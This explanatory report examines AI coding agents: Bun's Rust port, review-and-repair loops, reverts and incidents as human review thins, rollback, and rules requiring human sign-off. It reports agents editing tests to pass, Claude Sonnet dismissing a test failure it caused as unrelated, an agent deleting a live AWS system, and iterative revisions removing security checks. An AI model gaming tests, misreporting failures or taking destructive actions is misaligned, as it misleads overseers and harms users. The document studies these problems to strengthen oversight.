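Some edits to the tests would have been reasonable. For example, one test required Bun to report an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. Changing that test would be right, but the same kind of edit could hide a real fault, so when agents write the code, a person should approve any change to the tests that define correct behaviour.

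### What broke after the tests passed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all of which the team had fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. He describes four in detail:

| Fault in the Rust version | When it appeared | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The released program skipped a step that tracked edited files | Some React pages failed to reload, but only in the released version | Running this case on the version that users receive |
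| Bun crashed on some text with an odd number of bytes | UTF-16 text ended with a stray byte | Comparing both versions on random inputs |
| The limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272 | Real projects reached the limit | A test with a very large project |
| The package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" | A user ran an interactive update | Comparing the text that both versions print |

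Each fault appeared only under a combination of conditions that more than a million comparisons had missed. Better testing could probably have found all four, since the Zig version was available as a reference for the correct results. But a team would first have had to think of running a huge project or a particular menu on both versions.

A memory fault can be harder to detect, because the program may still give the right answer. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes a fault of this kind that developers were discussing two days after the merge. One function discarded the information that Rust uses to check how long memory stays valid, so code that the compiler accepted as safe could refer to memory that was no longer valid. Rust's guarantee failed because it depended on this function being correct.

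Bun now uses Miri, a tool that looks for such faults while a program runs, on a growing part of its code. According to the Rust project's documentation, Miri can show that code is unsound but not that it is sound, because it checks only the runs that someone tries. The team also feeds generated inputs around the clock to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, and this has exposed more faults that the test suite had missed. Sumner reports that 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes, which Claude writes and people review.

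There is also good evidence that the port works. Claude Code began using the Rust version in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found traces of it in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic had released it widely. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, had found that the old version leaked memory and failed to reconnect to databases after a pause. Prisma tested the Rust version on the same problems, and one of its engineers told Sumner that the new version handled them perfectly. Prisma's test is a useful outside check, although it covers only faults the company already knew about.

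Sumner merged the port after 11 days, but he wrote that he was not yet confident enough to release it at that point. Bun (2026) announced the first stable Rust version, 1.4.0, on 20 August, 14 weeks after all the tests had passed. The delay can't all have come from the port, because the release also contained many new features. Just before the release, Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* about a series of missed dates and more than 5,000 open pull requests. He also argued that the number of unsafe blocks meant the port had not delivered the promised memory safety.

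About 4% of the Rust code was inside such blocks in July, and most of them were a single line. Serious faults are therefore still possible, but this doesn't show that the port failed. Sumner's measurements suggest that memory use improved. After 2,000 builds of the same project, the old version used 6,745 MB and the new one 609 MB. Some of that improvement came from work the team did after the port.

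More faults appeared after the stable release. Version 1.4.1, released on 4 September, fixed 202 issues, and the release notes label at least 15 of them as regressions from 1.4.0. Some network requests timed out too early, some downloads could lose their final part, and Bun couldn't find certain addresses on private company networks. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists another 166 fixes in October.

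These can't all be blamed on the port. Version 1.4.0 also included rewritten networking code and hundreds of other changes, and many of the later fixes were for old faults. The release notes don't list which regressions came from the port. Testing for each reported fault in the last Zig version would separate old faults from new ones, but someone would still have to trace each new fault to the port or to a new feature.

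Bun has since added a tool that checks TypeScript code for errors. The tool is also a port of an existing program, and Bun says it passes all of TypeScript's own conformance tests. Few business programs have such a complete public definition of correct behaviour. The online shop can use its old checkout to test the parts that a change should leave alone. But the old checkout can't test a rule that the change is meant to alter, because it still applies the old version, so someone has to decide what the new result should be.

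## Do agents that correct their own work converge?

Once someone has decided what new result a program should produce, a coding agent can keep editing the code until the program produces it. Monperrus and StrongDM both rely on this loop to improve the code. It often does, but some loops damage code that already worked, and others run all night without finishing.

### One failing test

Suppose the online shop's agent responds to the discount-code complaint by removing every space from what the customer types. Its new test passes, but an older test fails with the message that gift card "4821 7730" was not found, because the gift-card page uses the same function and the shop stores card numbers with a space in the middle.

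The agent can make this test pass in several ways. It can remove spaces only at the ends, which is the right repair. It can keep removing every space but add an exception for gift cards, which leaves "SPRING 10" and "SPRING10" merged into one offer. It could also edit the older test, a form of gaming that a gate should forbid.

The quality of the feedback makes a large difference. The message includes the card number, and the space in it is a strong clue. If CI had reported only that one test failed, the agent would have had to guess. The stopping rule also matters, because an agent that stops as soon as every test passes will accept either of the first two repairs. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which the agent will detect only if a test covers it.

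### A simple model of the loop

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose each round removes a fraction *f* of the defects in the code and adds *g* new ones. A round that begins with *D* defects ends with

(1 − *f*) × *D* + *g*.

If an agent removes a fraction *f* of the remaining defects each round and adds *g* new ones, the defect count levels off at *g*/*f*, where each round adds as many defects as it removes. With ten defects at the start, *f* = 0.5 and *g* = 2, the count runs 10, 7, 5.5, 4.75 and approaches 4, so more rounds never bring it to zero.

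| Defects at the start | *f* | *g* | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 15.0 | No limit |

In the first row, three rounds achieve almost 90% of the loop's total improvement. The second row has the same *f* and *g*, but the code starts out nearly clean, so the loop makes it worse. In the third row, the loop would eventually remove every defect, but slowly, because each round exposes few of them. The last row describes defects that the feedback never reveals, such as a security hole that no test covers. The agent can't remove these, so they accumulate.

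Real loops are less regular than the model. Agents probably fix the easy defects first, so *f* should fall as the rounds go on. The model also gives the same weight to a misspelt message and a double charge.

### Rereading the code and running it

Early research on models that check their own answers was discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model tries to improve its first answer without outside information. The models of the time struggled to do this (*f* was low, in the terms of the model above), and sometimes their answers got worse (*g* was not zero).

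Those models are old, and the experiments tested reasoning, not programming. McCarthy says newer models accumulate correct work instead of errors, but he gives no measurements. Recent models still miss many errors when they only reread their work. In Song's experiment, two Claude reviews of Claude's own work missed more than half of the planted errors.

A coding agent can also run the program, which gives it information that it can't get by rereading the code. During Bun's port to Rust, the number of files with failing tests fell from 972 to 23 in two days and then to zero. Those tests had not detected any of the 19 faults that Sumner later listed. As the model would predict, the loop converged only on what the tests measured.

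Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, estimates that final results are two to three times better when Claude can verify its own work, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*. This is an employee's impression of his own product, and it's unclear how "two to three times better" would be measured. Osmani recommends giving agents feedback from property-based tests, end-to-end tests that use the whole program as a customer would, and differential tests that compare two versions of a program on the same inputs.

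### Repairs that break working code

*How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes an experiment in which the feedback was written criticism. On Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, one agent wrote a fix, a second reviewed it, and a third acted on the comments. Imbue then ran the benchmark's hidden tests on the code from before and after the third agent's changes.

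In Imbue's trials of review and repair, the average score did not change significantly, and in more than 70% of trials the score did not change at all. Some reviews helped. One fix went from passing 22 of its 23 tests to passing all of them, with every model and comment format Imbue used for the repair. The fixer also sometimes corrected real problems that the tests did not cover, and these corrections did not raise the score.

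To measure the damage separately, Imbue ran the reviewer on 15 fixes that already passed every test. It flagged eight, six for needing more tests and two for a real problem or a possible edge case. After the repairs, one of the 15 no longer passed. With so few cases, the true rate could be below 1% or around 30%, but this one failure shows that *g* is not always zero.

In one of Imbue's cases, Claude Opus had correctly fixed a bug in how a web browser reads colours, and the reviewer asked only for more tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added them but also rewrote the rounding. When this made a test fail, Sonnet dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes and finished.

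Longer comments led to more of this overreach. Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when it saw the reviewer's full reasoning, compared with 19 when it saw only a summary. Opus changed 11 lines with the full reasoning and 9 with the summary. On one task, the code passed 16 of 17 tests before the review. It still passed 16 after Sonnet saw the summary and changed four lines, but only 8 after Sonnet saw the full comments and changed 113 lines across eight files.

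The breakdown of that last score should worry anyone who relies on existing tests. Eight of the 17 tests existed before the task, and the other nine checked the new work. Before the repair, the code passed seven of the older tests and all nine new ones. Afterwards it failed all nine new tests, so the eight it passed must have been the older ones. A loop that ran only the older tests would have recorded an improvement from seven to eight.

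Sonnet's worst regressions disappeared when Imbue told the fixer to address an issue only if confident, or otherwise allowed it to skip hard ones. Opus had caused little damage even without this permission. Imbue suggests that people handle what the agent skips. Anthropic's `/ship` command can also skip some review findings, because it fixes only those it judges valid, according to Osmani.

### Security over many rounds

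Two studies tracked code security through repeated revisions. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), a model revised code ten times. Even when the prompts asked for better security, only 27% of rounds produced a net improvement, mostly within the first three. Those gains often came from obvious measures such as checking user input. Later rounds introduced subtler vulnerabilities, and the code was less secure after ten rounds than at the start.

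*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) studied 96 chains of revisions by GPT-4o and found a degradation rate of 28.6% even when the prompts explicitly asked the model to strengthen security. The paper attributes this to competing goals. The model is also trying to add features, speed up the program and tidy the code, and it may delete a check that seems to be in the way if security appears only as a request in the prompt.

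GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other study appeared in June 2025, so neither shows how often current agents do this. But the explanation probably still applies to them. An agent gets immediate feedback when it breaks a feature that has a test, and none when it removes a protection that has no test. This is the case in the last row of the table, and a better model can lower *g* without making the missing protection visible. A security test that fails when someone removes the check would help more than another sentence in the prompt.

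*From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for multi-round reviews, reports that AI reviewers also perform worse in later rounds and often forget defects or lose track of their status. An agent could therefore pass a late review because the reviewer has forgotten an earlier objection.

### The change that went through fifty rounds

On the Claude Code team, an AI reviewer and an agent got stuck in a loop while working on an internal command-line tool, passing one change back and forth more than 50 times overnight. Part of the problem, as @IT explains, is that an agent responds to every minor remark, including some that a human author would ignore, and each response brings another review.

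Afterwards the team ran `git blame`, a command that shows which edit last touched each line, on the code that the reviewer kept flagging. About 59% of it had been there since the first review. The reviewer was finding old bugs a few at a time, so most of the delay came from a low *f*. The other 41% came from later edits, which may have introduced new bugs. That figure could overstate the share of new bugs, because when an agent edits a line without fixing the bug in it, `git blame` attributes the line to the later edit.

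A loop that slowly uncovers old defects looks the same from the outside as one that keeps creating new ones. A team whose loops run long can use `git blame` to check whether the findings are in old code or in code the repairs added. If most are in old code, the first review needs to be more thorough, whereas findings in new code mean the repairs need to be smaller and more careful.

Anthropic then changed its rules for repeat reviews. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, according to paddo. @IT gives the results:

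| Internal changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in one round of review and repair | 65% | 78% |
| Needed five rounds or more | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Average reviews before passing | 2.08 | 1.32 |

The new rules clearly saved time, but the drop in rounds isn't evidence of better code, since a reviewer that stops earlier will produce fewer rounds whether or not defects remain. The team tracks recall as well as the number of rounds, and its written priorities put catching bugs ahead of saving rounds. @IT's summary gives no recall figures from before and after the change, so it's unclear whether the shorter reviews miss more bugs.

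paddo's own loop has no cap. One large change went round after round, and each round found more bugs in how the program handled refunds. Many were real, though he suspects that earlier repairs had caused some of them. If he had stopped after three rounds and merged, customers might have met the rest. But Anthropic's cap tells the author to reconsider the design, which is a sensible response to refund code that keeps yielding bugs. A cap is dangerous only if reaching it counts as approval.

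### Reviewers who agree on the problem but not the repair

Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes a loop that reached its limit without fixing the main fault. The task was to make an application confirm a user's password and current email address before changing the address. The agent built the new procedure correctly but left in place an older route that let anyone using it change the address immediately.

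The security reviewer spotted the bypass in the first round. The agent then made the older route reject any request that contained an email address, which broke other parts of the program that routinely sent the whole user record. It undid that damage in the second round, and four reviewers then reported the bypass again. The loop ended after three rounds and about half an hour, with the bypass still open and 37 findings, seven of them serious enough to block a merge.

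One reviewer proposed that the program reject the email address, another that it strip the address from the request, and a third that it ignore the address. The agent received these repairs as separate items in a list and could not satisfy all three, so someone had to choose among them.

Contrast Security sells security software, and this was a single run. The company says most of its runs converge, but it complains that a loop that has run out of rounds looks exactly like one that has finished, unless somebody records the difference. It recommends handing the change to a person if the number of blocking findings has not fallen between the last two rounds. In this run the number rose from one to seven, so under that rule a person would have received the change after the second review.

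That rule is better than a cap alone, but the number of findings can be misleading. Several of the seven findings described the same bypass. In a case like Anthropic's, the number might rise because the reviewer had noticed old bugs it previously missed, which is some progress. Contrast Security's other signal, the same finding in two consecutive rounds, is harder to misread.

### When to stop and when to ask a person

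Stopping when every test passes is defensible if the agent can't edit the tests and they cover the behaviour that matters. The tests must also run after the last edit, since any repair can break something. With an AI reviewer, it is enough to require that no blocking finding remains. Waiting until the reviewer has no comments at all is a poor rule, because it may always find another minor point. *Models should verify each other*, a set of UT Austin course slides, lists this rule among common misunderstandings and teaches students to limit the rounds, then either show evidence or go to a human.

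A limit of about three rounds is a reasonable default. Most of the improvements in the ten-round security study came in the early rounds, and only 8.9% of Anthropic's changes needed five or more rounds even before the new rules. Neither result shows that three is better than two or four. A time limit, such as the seven days `/ship` spends watching a pull request, controls how long an agent works but doesn't show whether the work is improving.

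The agent should hand the change to a person before the limit if a blocking finding remains after a repair, reviewers want incompatible repairs, or a test that used to pass fails and the agent calls the failure unrelated. The person should get the best version so far, which may not be the latest. In Imbue's browser example, the best version was the code from before the review.

A team can also keep the reasoning from earlier rounds so that later agents don't have to start again. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, has agents write an evidence file for judgements that no test can settle. The file lists the inputs and explains the reasoning. CI checks that the file exists and that the inputs are still accurate. If an input has changed, the agent must reconsider its judgement. Suppose the shop's agent had concluded that removing every space was safe because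 no two current offers differed only by a space. If the list of offers was one of the recorded inputs, adding "SPRING 10" would make the check fail. Matsakis is still experimenting with the idea, and CI can't check whether the original reasoning was sound.

Without such a file, nothing in the loop would warn the shop. The agent would add its exception for gift cards, every test would pass, and the AI reviewer might not object. The loop would converge in two rounds, even though the agent had merged two offers into one. Quick convergence therefore doesn't justify waiving a human approval that the change's risk tier requires.

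## What happens to failures when fewer people read the code, and can rollback contain them?

If the shop merges the change that turns two offers into one, some customers will pay the wrong price. The damage depends on how soon somebody notices and whether the shop can repair it. Several companies have published figures from the period when people began reading less of their code. Most report that reverts did not become more common, but one large dataset shows many more incidents.

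### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. The company supplied its records but took no part in the analysis, so the study is more independent than what Meta and Anthropic have published about themselves.

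By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written. The total number of changes had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

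The remaining human review also became thinner. The share of changes that reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. A reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it silently, but the typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while the number of changes they commented on stayed at about three a month.

The share of changes that merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they warn that these measures don't capture defects, incidents or maintainability. Even if the revert rate had stayed flat, the company would have had 3.1 times as many reverts.

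The revert rate counts changes that undo earlier ones. It doesn't measure how often AI-written changes were later reverted, so it doesn't show whether they were safer. AI-written changes were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, perhaps only because people usually do the reverting themselves.

The bug-fix data are harder to interpret. After developers adopted AI, their output of bug fixes grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for changes of all kinds. Some of those fixes may have repaired old faults and others new ones. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to start a bug fix in the same repository, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to start a new feature, so they may simply have been busier. The similar increases are mildly reassuring, although the test couldn't show whether a fix touched the same files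 as the AI-written change, and it excluded fixes by other people.

The company sped up by sending a smaller share of its changes through human review, although the number that people reviewed still more than doubled. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all changes took at least 66 hours, and that figure later fell. Among changes that a person commented on, the slowest tenth still took at least about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

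Human review is becoming sparser elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects and found that human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other changes. Longer code, rather than less attentive reviewers, could explain part of that decline.

### Why Faros reports more incidents

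Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports much worse results, based on two years of data from 22,000 developers. Faros sells software for measuring and managing AI-assisted development, so it gains when companies worry about the quality of AI-written code. For each team, it compared the two quarters of lowest AI use with the two of highest. Incidents per merged change rose by 242.7%, and changes merged without any review, human or AI, rose by 31.3%. If the second figure refers to the rate, a team that used to merge 10% of its changes unreviewed would now merge about 13%.

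The 242.7% increase is hard to reconcile with Faros's other results. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged changes per developer by 16.2%. If the number of developers stayed constant, that would mean about 36% more incidents per change. The measures may cover different companies, since Faros required data from only six companies for each measure. The difference could also come from averaging percentages across teams. Suppose one team goes from 1 incident per 100 changes to 6, a 500% increase, and another goes from 10 to 9, a 10% decrease. The average change is a 245% increase, but the teams' combined incidents rose only 36%, from 11 to 15. Faros doesn't explain how it combined its teams' results.

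Newer data from Faros, in *The AI code quality mirage* (2026, updated in September), shows a much smaller rise in incidents per change, 14.5%. Monthly incidents rose by 125.4%, and unreviewed merges by 76.3%. Together, the two incident figures imply about twice as many changes, each slightly more likely to cause an incident. This is fairly close to what He and colleagues found, and it suggests that companies are having more failures mainly because they ship more changes.

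The remaining differences have several likely causes, including what each study counts. When engineers repair a failure with a new edit, Faros records an incident but He and colleagues record no revert.

The samples also differ. He and colleagues studied a single company that was enthusiastic about AI, did not limit spending on it, and had many new repositories. Faros's sample covers thousands of teams, but it published only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use, so it would have left out any measure that stayed flat.

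AI use also rose over time almost everywhere, so the quarters of highest use in the Faros data are probably the most recent. Anything else that changed in those months, such as layoffs, a growing customer base or more careful recording of incidents, would look like an effect of AI. He and colleagues handled this problem well for output by comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, but their company-wide figures on review and reverts are simple trends. In both datasets the amount of code, its authors and its reviewers all changed together, so neither can be used to isolate the effect of removing the human reviewer.

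### Automatic approval at Intercom and Customer.io

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that AI approves more than 19% of the changes in its two main codebases with no human reviewer. Separate agents check, among other things, that the edits match their description, the logic is right and the change is safe. They do not approve large changes. The engineer who ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to roll it back. Code reaches customers an average of 12 minutes after merging.

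Intercom says that downtime from breaking changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. Downtime is a better measure than a revert rate because it reflects harm to customers. But it depends on both how often failures happen and how long they last, so faster rollback could have reduced it even if more bad changes got through. People were also still approving most changes.

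Intercom also reports that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. These figures compare who wrote the changes, not who reviewed them, and engineers may have kept the harder work for themselves. Intercom adds that people had approved all the product changes that caused past outages. That is weak evidence about human reviewers if people were approving every change at the time.

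Intercom may be the anonymous company that He and colleagues describe. Both companies sell a customer-support platform, and both had a chief technology officer who set a goal of doubling output within twelve months. Nobody has confirmed that they are the same company, but it would be unwise to count their successes as independent evidence.

Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes at Customer.io, which sells marketing software. Merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. But 500 changes are too few to establish safety. If the true incident rate were 0.6%, 500 changes would still pass without an incident about 5% of the time. At the 0.17% rate that Abreu and colleagues measured across ordinary changes at Meta, this would happen 43% of the time.

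### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

The press has linked Amazon's outages to AI-assisted changes more often than any other failures, but the accounts conflict. According to The Decoder (2026), Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 when it deleted and recreated a customer-facing system at AWS, the company's cloud business. Amazon blamed a user's misconfigured access controls and said, in a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, that the event affected one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions. It nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

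*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week of March 2026. In one, customers could not check out for nearly six hours. A briefing note quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a recent trend of incidents. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of the note, said someone had removed a reference to such changes before the engineering meeting. It also reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

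Amazon disputes most of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies reports that engineers who use AI tools face new approval requirements, and it told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

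Amazon may still have increased human review. NDTV, relying on a Business Insider report about internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers must get two reviews before deploying a change. If that rule covered every change to those systems, it would be consistent with Amazon's denial of a special rule for AI users.

The public accounts don't identify who reviewed the changes behind the outages, so they don't show whether closer reading would have prevented the outages. Counts of faults in AI-written code would miss failures like the wiki incident, in which the AI tool contributed by giving advice that a person acted on.

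### Faults that nobody reverts

A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change, and decides that undoing the change is the best repair. Many faults never lead to a revert because one of these steps doesn't happen.

Some failures are silent. When the shop merges "SPRING 10" and "SPRING10", customers who receive the larger discount have no reason to complain. A function that lets every user open every file works normally for honest users, so the fault may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

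Other failures take longer to appear. A program may leak a little memory with each request and crash only after a week, or reach a limit on stored records a year after the change. By then other code may depend on the change, so engineers repair the fault with a new edit instead of reverting. Bun's port to Rust merged as one enormous change that introduced at least 19 faults. The team fixed them one by one, so the change counts as a complete success when measured by revert rate.

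A rise in silent or slow faults can therefore leave the revert rate unchanged. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 20 faults when people review them. Eight of the faults break something immediately, so engineers revert those changes. Without human review, 15 more faults get through, all of them silent. The total rises from 20 to 35, but the revert rate stays at 0.8%. This pattern is plausible because tests and monitoring detect crashes far better than they detect two wrongly merged offers.

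A team would learn more by tracing every defect it finds to the change that caused it, regardless of how it fixed the defect, and by tracking each change for the same number of months. It also needs to look for faults that nobody reports. For example, the shop could compare the price each customer paid with the terms of the offer.

### What rollback can undo

Rolling back stops a faulty version, but it doesn't reverse what that version did while it was running.

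| What the faulty version did | Effect of rolling back | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed the checkout page | Customers can order again | Lost sales |
| Charged customers twice | New orders cost the right amount | Refunds, bank fees and complaints |
| Deleted order records | The deletions stop | Missing records, unless a backup has them |
| Wrote passwords to a public log | The program stops writing them | Passwords that outsiders may have copied |
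| Stored data in a new format | The old version may be unable to read it | Data that someone must convert back |

In the last case, rolling back can cause a second failure. Engineers usually avoid this by adding the new format alongside the old one and deleting the old one only when they are sure they won't need to roll back.

The shop can make other permanent actions reversible for a time. It could mark records as deleted and erase them 30 days later, or hold a batch of refunds for an hour before sending the money. It can't undo a password leak this way, because replacing the password doesn't take back whatever an intruder has already read.

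In the AWS case, as the press reported it, the agent damaged a live system directly, so reverting code would not have restored what it deleted. Tighter limits on the agent's permissions would have helped more than closer review of its code.

Staged release works best when the fault is frequent. Suppose the shop takes 6,000 orders an hour and a new version double-charges one customer in 50. If everyone gets that version and the shop needs half an hour to react, it will overcharge about 60 people. If only 1% of customers get it at first, the shop will overcharge an average of 0.6 people in the same half hour.

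A rarer fault can pass through the first stage unnoticed. If the new version double-charges only one customer in 5,000, a stage that handles 60 orders an hour will produce one case roughly every 83 hours. The shop would probably have widened the release by then, and the fault would affect about 29 customers a day. A small first stage also offers little protection against a leaked password, since only one person needs to see it to misuse it.

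### When a human review pays for itself

Rollback and staged release affect the case for human review because they lower *L*, the loss if a fault reaches customers. In the cost comparison based on Monperrus's argument, review pays for itself when *p* × *h* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that a serious fault remains after the automated checks, *h* is the chance that a person would catch it, and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose *p* is 0.5%, *h* is 30% and *c* is $50. Then review pays only if the fault would cost more than 50 ÷ (0.005 × 0.3), or about $33,000. The table varies these invented inputs:

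| Chance that a fault remains | Chance that a person catches it | Cost of the review | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30% | $50 | $33,000 |
| 0.1% | 30% | $50 | $167,000 |
| 2% | 30% | $50 | $8,300 |
| 0.5% | 10% | $50 | $100,000 |
| 0.5% | 2% | $5 | $50,000 |

The last row represents a reviewer who glances at the code and approves it without comment. This costs a tenth as much as a proper review but catches so little that it is worse value. A company that asks its reviewers to hurry when the queue grows may end up with reviews like this.

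With the inputs in the first row, a $50 review isn't worthwhile for a change that could break the checkout page and that the shop could roll back for a total loss of $2,000. The review is worthwhile for a change that could destroy $500,000 worth of order records, because it would prevent an average of $750 in losses per change. Both changes are equally likely to contain a fault, but a rollback would leave more damage unrepaired after the second.

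None of these companies has published the numbers needed to apply the formula to its own code. In practice, *h* probably falls as reviewers get busier, and *c* should include the cost of waiting.

The loss is the easiest input to underestimate, because it has to be an average that includes rare disasters. Suppose 99 faults in 100 cost $1,000 each and the other costs $5 million. The average is about $51,000, well above the $33,000 break-even point. But there is a 60% chance that a team's first 50 faults would include no disaster. A team with that record would estimate the average loss at $1,000 and conclude that human review wasn't worth the money.

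## Where rules and accountability still require a named person

A law, a contract or an auditor may require a team to keep human review even if the team calculates that it isn't worth its cost. Monperrus would keep human reviewers for regulated code for this reason. But fewer rules require a person to read code than some companies' own policies suggest, and several rules that require a named person only need that person to approve something other than the code.

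### What the payment-card standard requires

Businesses that handle card payments must follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the card industry enforces through contracts. An unofficial copy of the current text, version 4.0.1, appears in WithPCI's *6.2.3 Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released*. Clause 6.2.3 requires a company to check its own software for security vulnerabilities before release and fix any it finds. These reviews "may be performed using either manual or automated processes", so the clause doesn't require a person to read the code, and an AI reviewer could satisfy it.

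The AI reviewer would still have to do what the clause describes. Assessors, who check whether a company complies, examine evidence of past reviews, so a general comment that the code looks fine would probably not be enough. The review must cover emerging vulnerabilities as well as known ones, and a model may miss the newest unless the team supplies recent information. The company must also make appropriate corrections before release, so if a developer can close a finding by replying "won't fix", as in Cloudflare's system, the company would need a record of why no correction was appropriate.

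The conditions are stricter if people do the reviewing. According to WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, the reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know secure coding, and management must approve the change before release. "Management" here includes anyone with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer. A manual review therefore involves at least three people, including the author. Clause 6.2.3 sets no such minimum for an automated review, so a company with two developers might find it easier to comply by using an AI reviewer than by having one developer review the other's code.

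It is less clear who counts as the author when an agent wrote the code. If the agent does, the developer who prompted it could act as the independent reviewer, but if the developer does, someone else must review the change. Treating the developer as the author better fits the purpose of the rule, since the developer may have given the agent a mistaken assumption.

Automated review doesn't remove people entirely, because a separate clause covers every change to a live system. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1* requires a company's procedures to include "Documented change approval by authorized parties". To count an AI reviewer as an authorised party, a company would have to persuade its assessor, who would probably expect a person.

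Some organisations ask for more than clause 6.2.3 does. SecurityMetrics, a security vendor, says in its article *Code Reviews* that someone other than the author must review the code, whether manually or automatically, and cites the clause by an old number. Stanford University IT's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews policy* also has people other than the author review code changes. Both practices are sensible, but they go beyond what the current clause requires for automated review.

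The standard's publisher, the PCI Security Standards Council, is stricter about assessors than about code reviewers. Its guidance for assessors, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), allows AI to help with an assessment but not to take the assessor's role. A company may therefore let AI review its code, but a person must judge whether that review met the standard.

### Financial reporting, supply chains and aircraft

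The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify its financial reports. Management must also assess the controls that keep those reports accurate. The Act doesn't mention code review, but it affects programmers because software calculates many of the figures in the accounts, so an unauthorised change to a billing program could make the reports wrong.

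Auditors make more detailed demands, normally looking for evidence that someone authorised and tested each change to such a program and that its author could not put it into service alone. An AI reviewer could supply some of this evidence, but it does not suit the way auditors test automated controls. A conventional program that blocks payments above a limit does the same thing every time, so an auditor can test it a few times and then confirm that nobody has altered it. An AI reviewer may give different answers about the same change, and its supplier may replace the model during the year. The company would probably have to test samples throughout the year to show that the reviewer still worked.

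Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that Meta avoids this problem by excluding code covered by the Act from automatic approval. The exclusion is company policy, and the Act does not forbid automatic approval.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary standard that helps companies show that nobody has tampered with a program on its way to customers. Its highest level for source code requires two trusted people to agree to each change, and it defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer can't be one of the two. This requirement mainly protects against a dishonest employee or a stolen account. A company that relies on AI review alone can still meet the lower levels.

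Aviation regulators accept DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is safe enough to fly. For the most critical software, many checks must be independent, which usually means someone other than the developer performs them. The standard allows a tool to replace a human check, but if nobody verifies the tool's results, the company must first *qualify* the tool by showing that it dependably does a specified job.

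Qualification is realistic for a program that measures test coverage, but it would be very hard for a language model, because nobody can specify in advance which faults the model will detect. Having a person confirm the model's findings wouldn't help, because the danger is in the faults it doesn't report. An aircraft manufacturer could still run an AI reviewer in addition to the required checks.

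### When GitHub counts Copilot's approval

For most software, which falls outside these standards, the rule that stops a merge is a setting on the site that hosts the code. On GitHub, a team can require a certain number of approvals before a change merges. Copilot's reviews originally didn't count towards that number, because GitHub had Copilot leave only comments.

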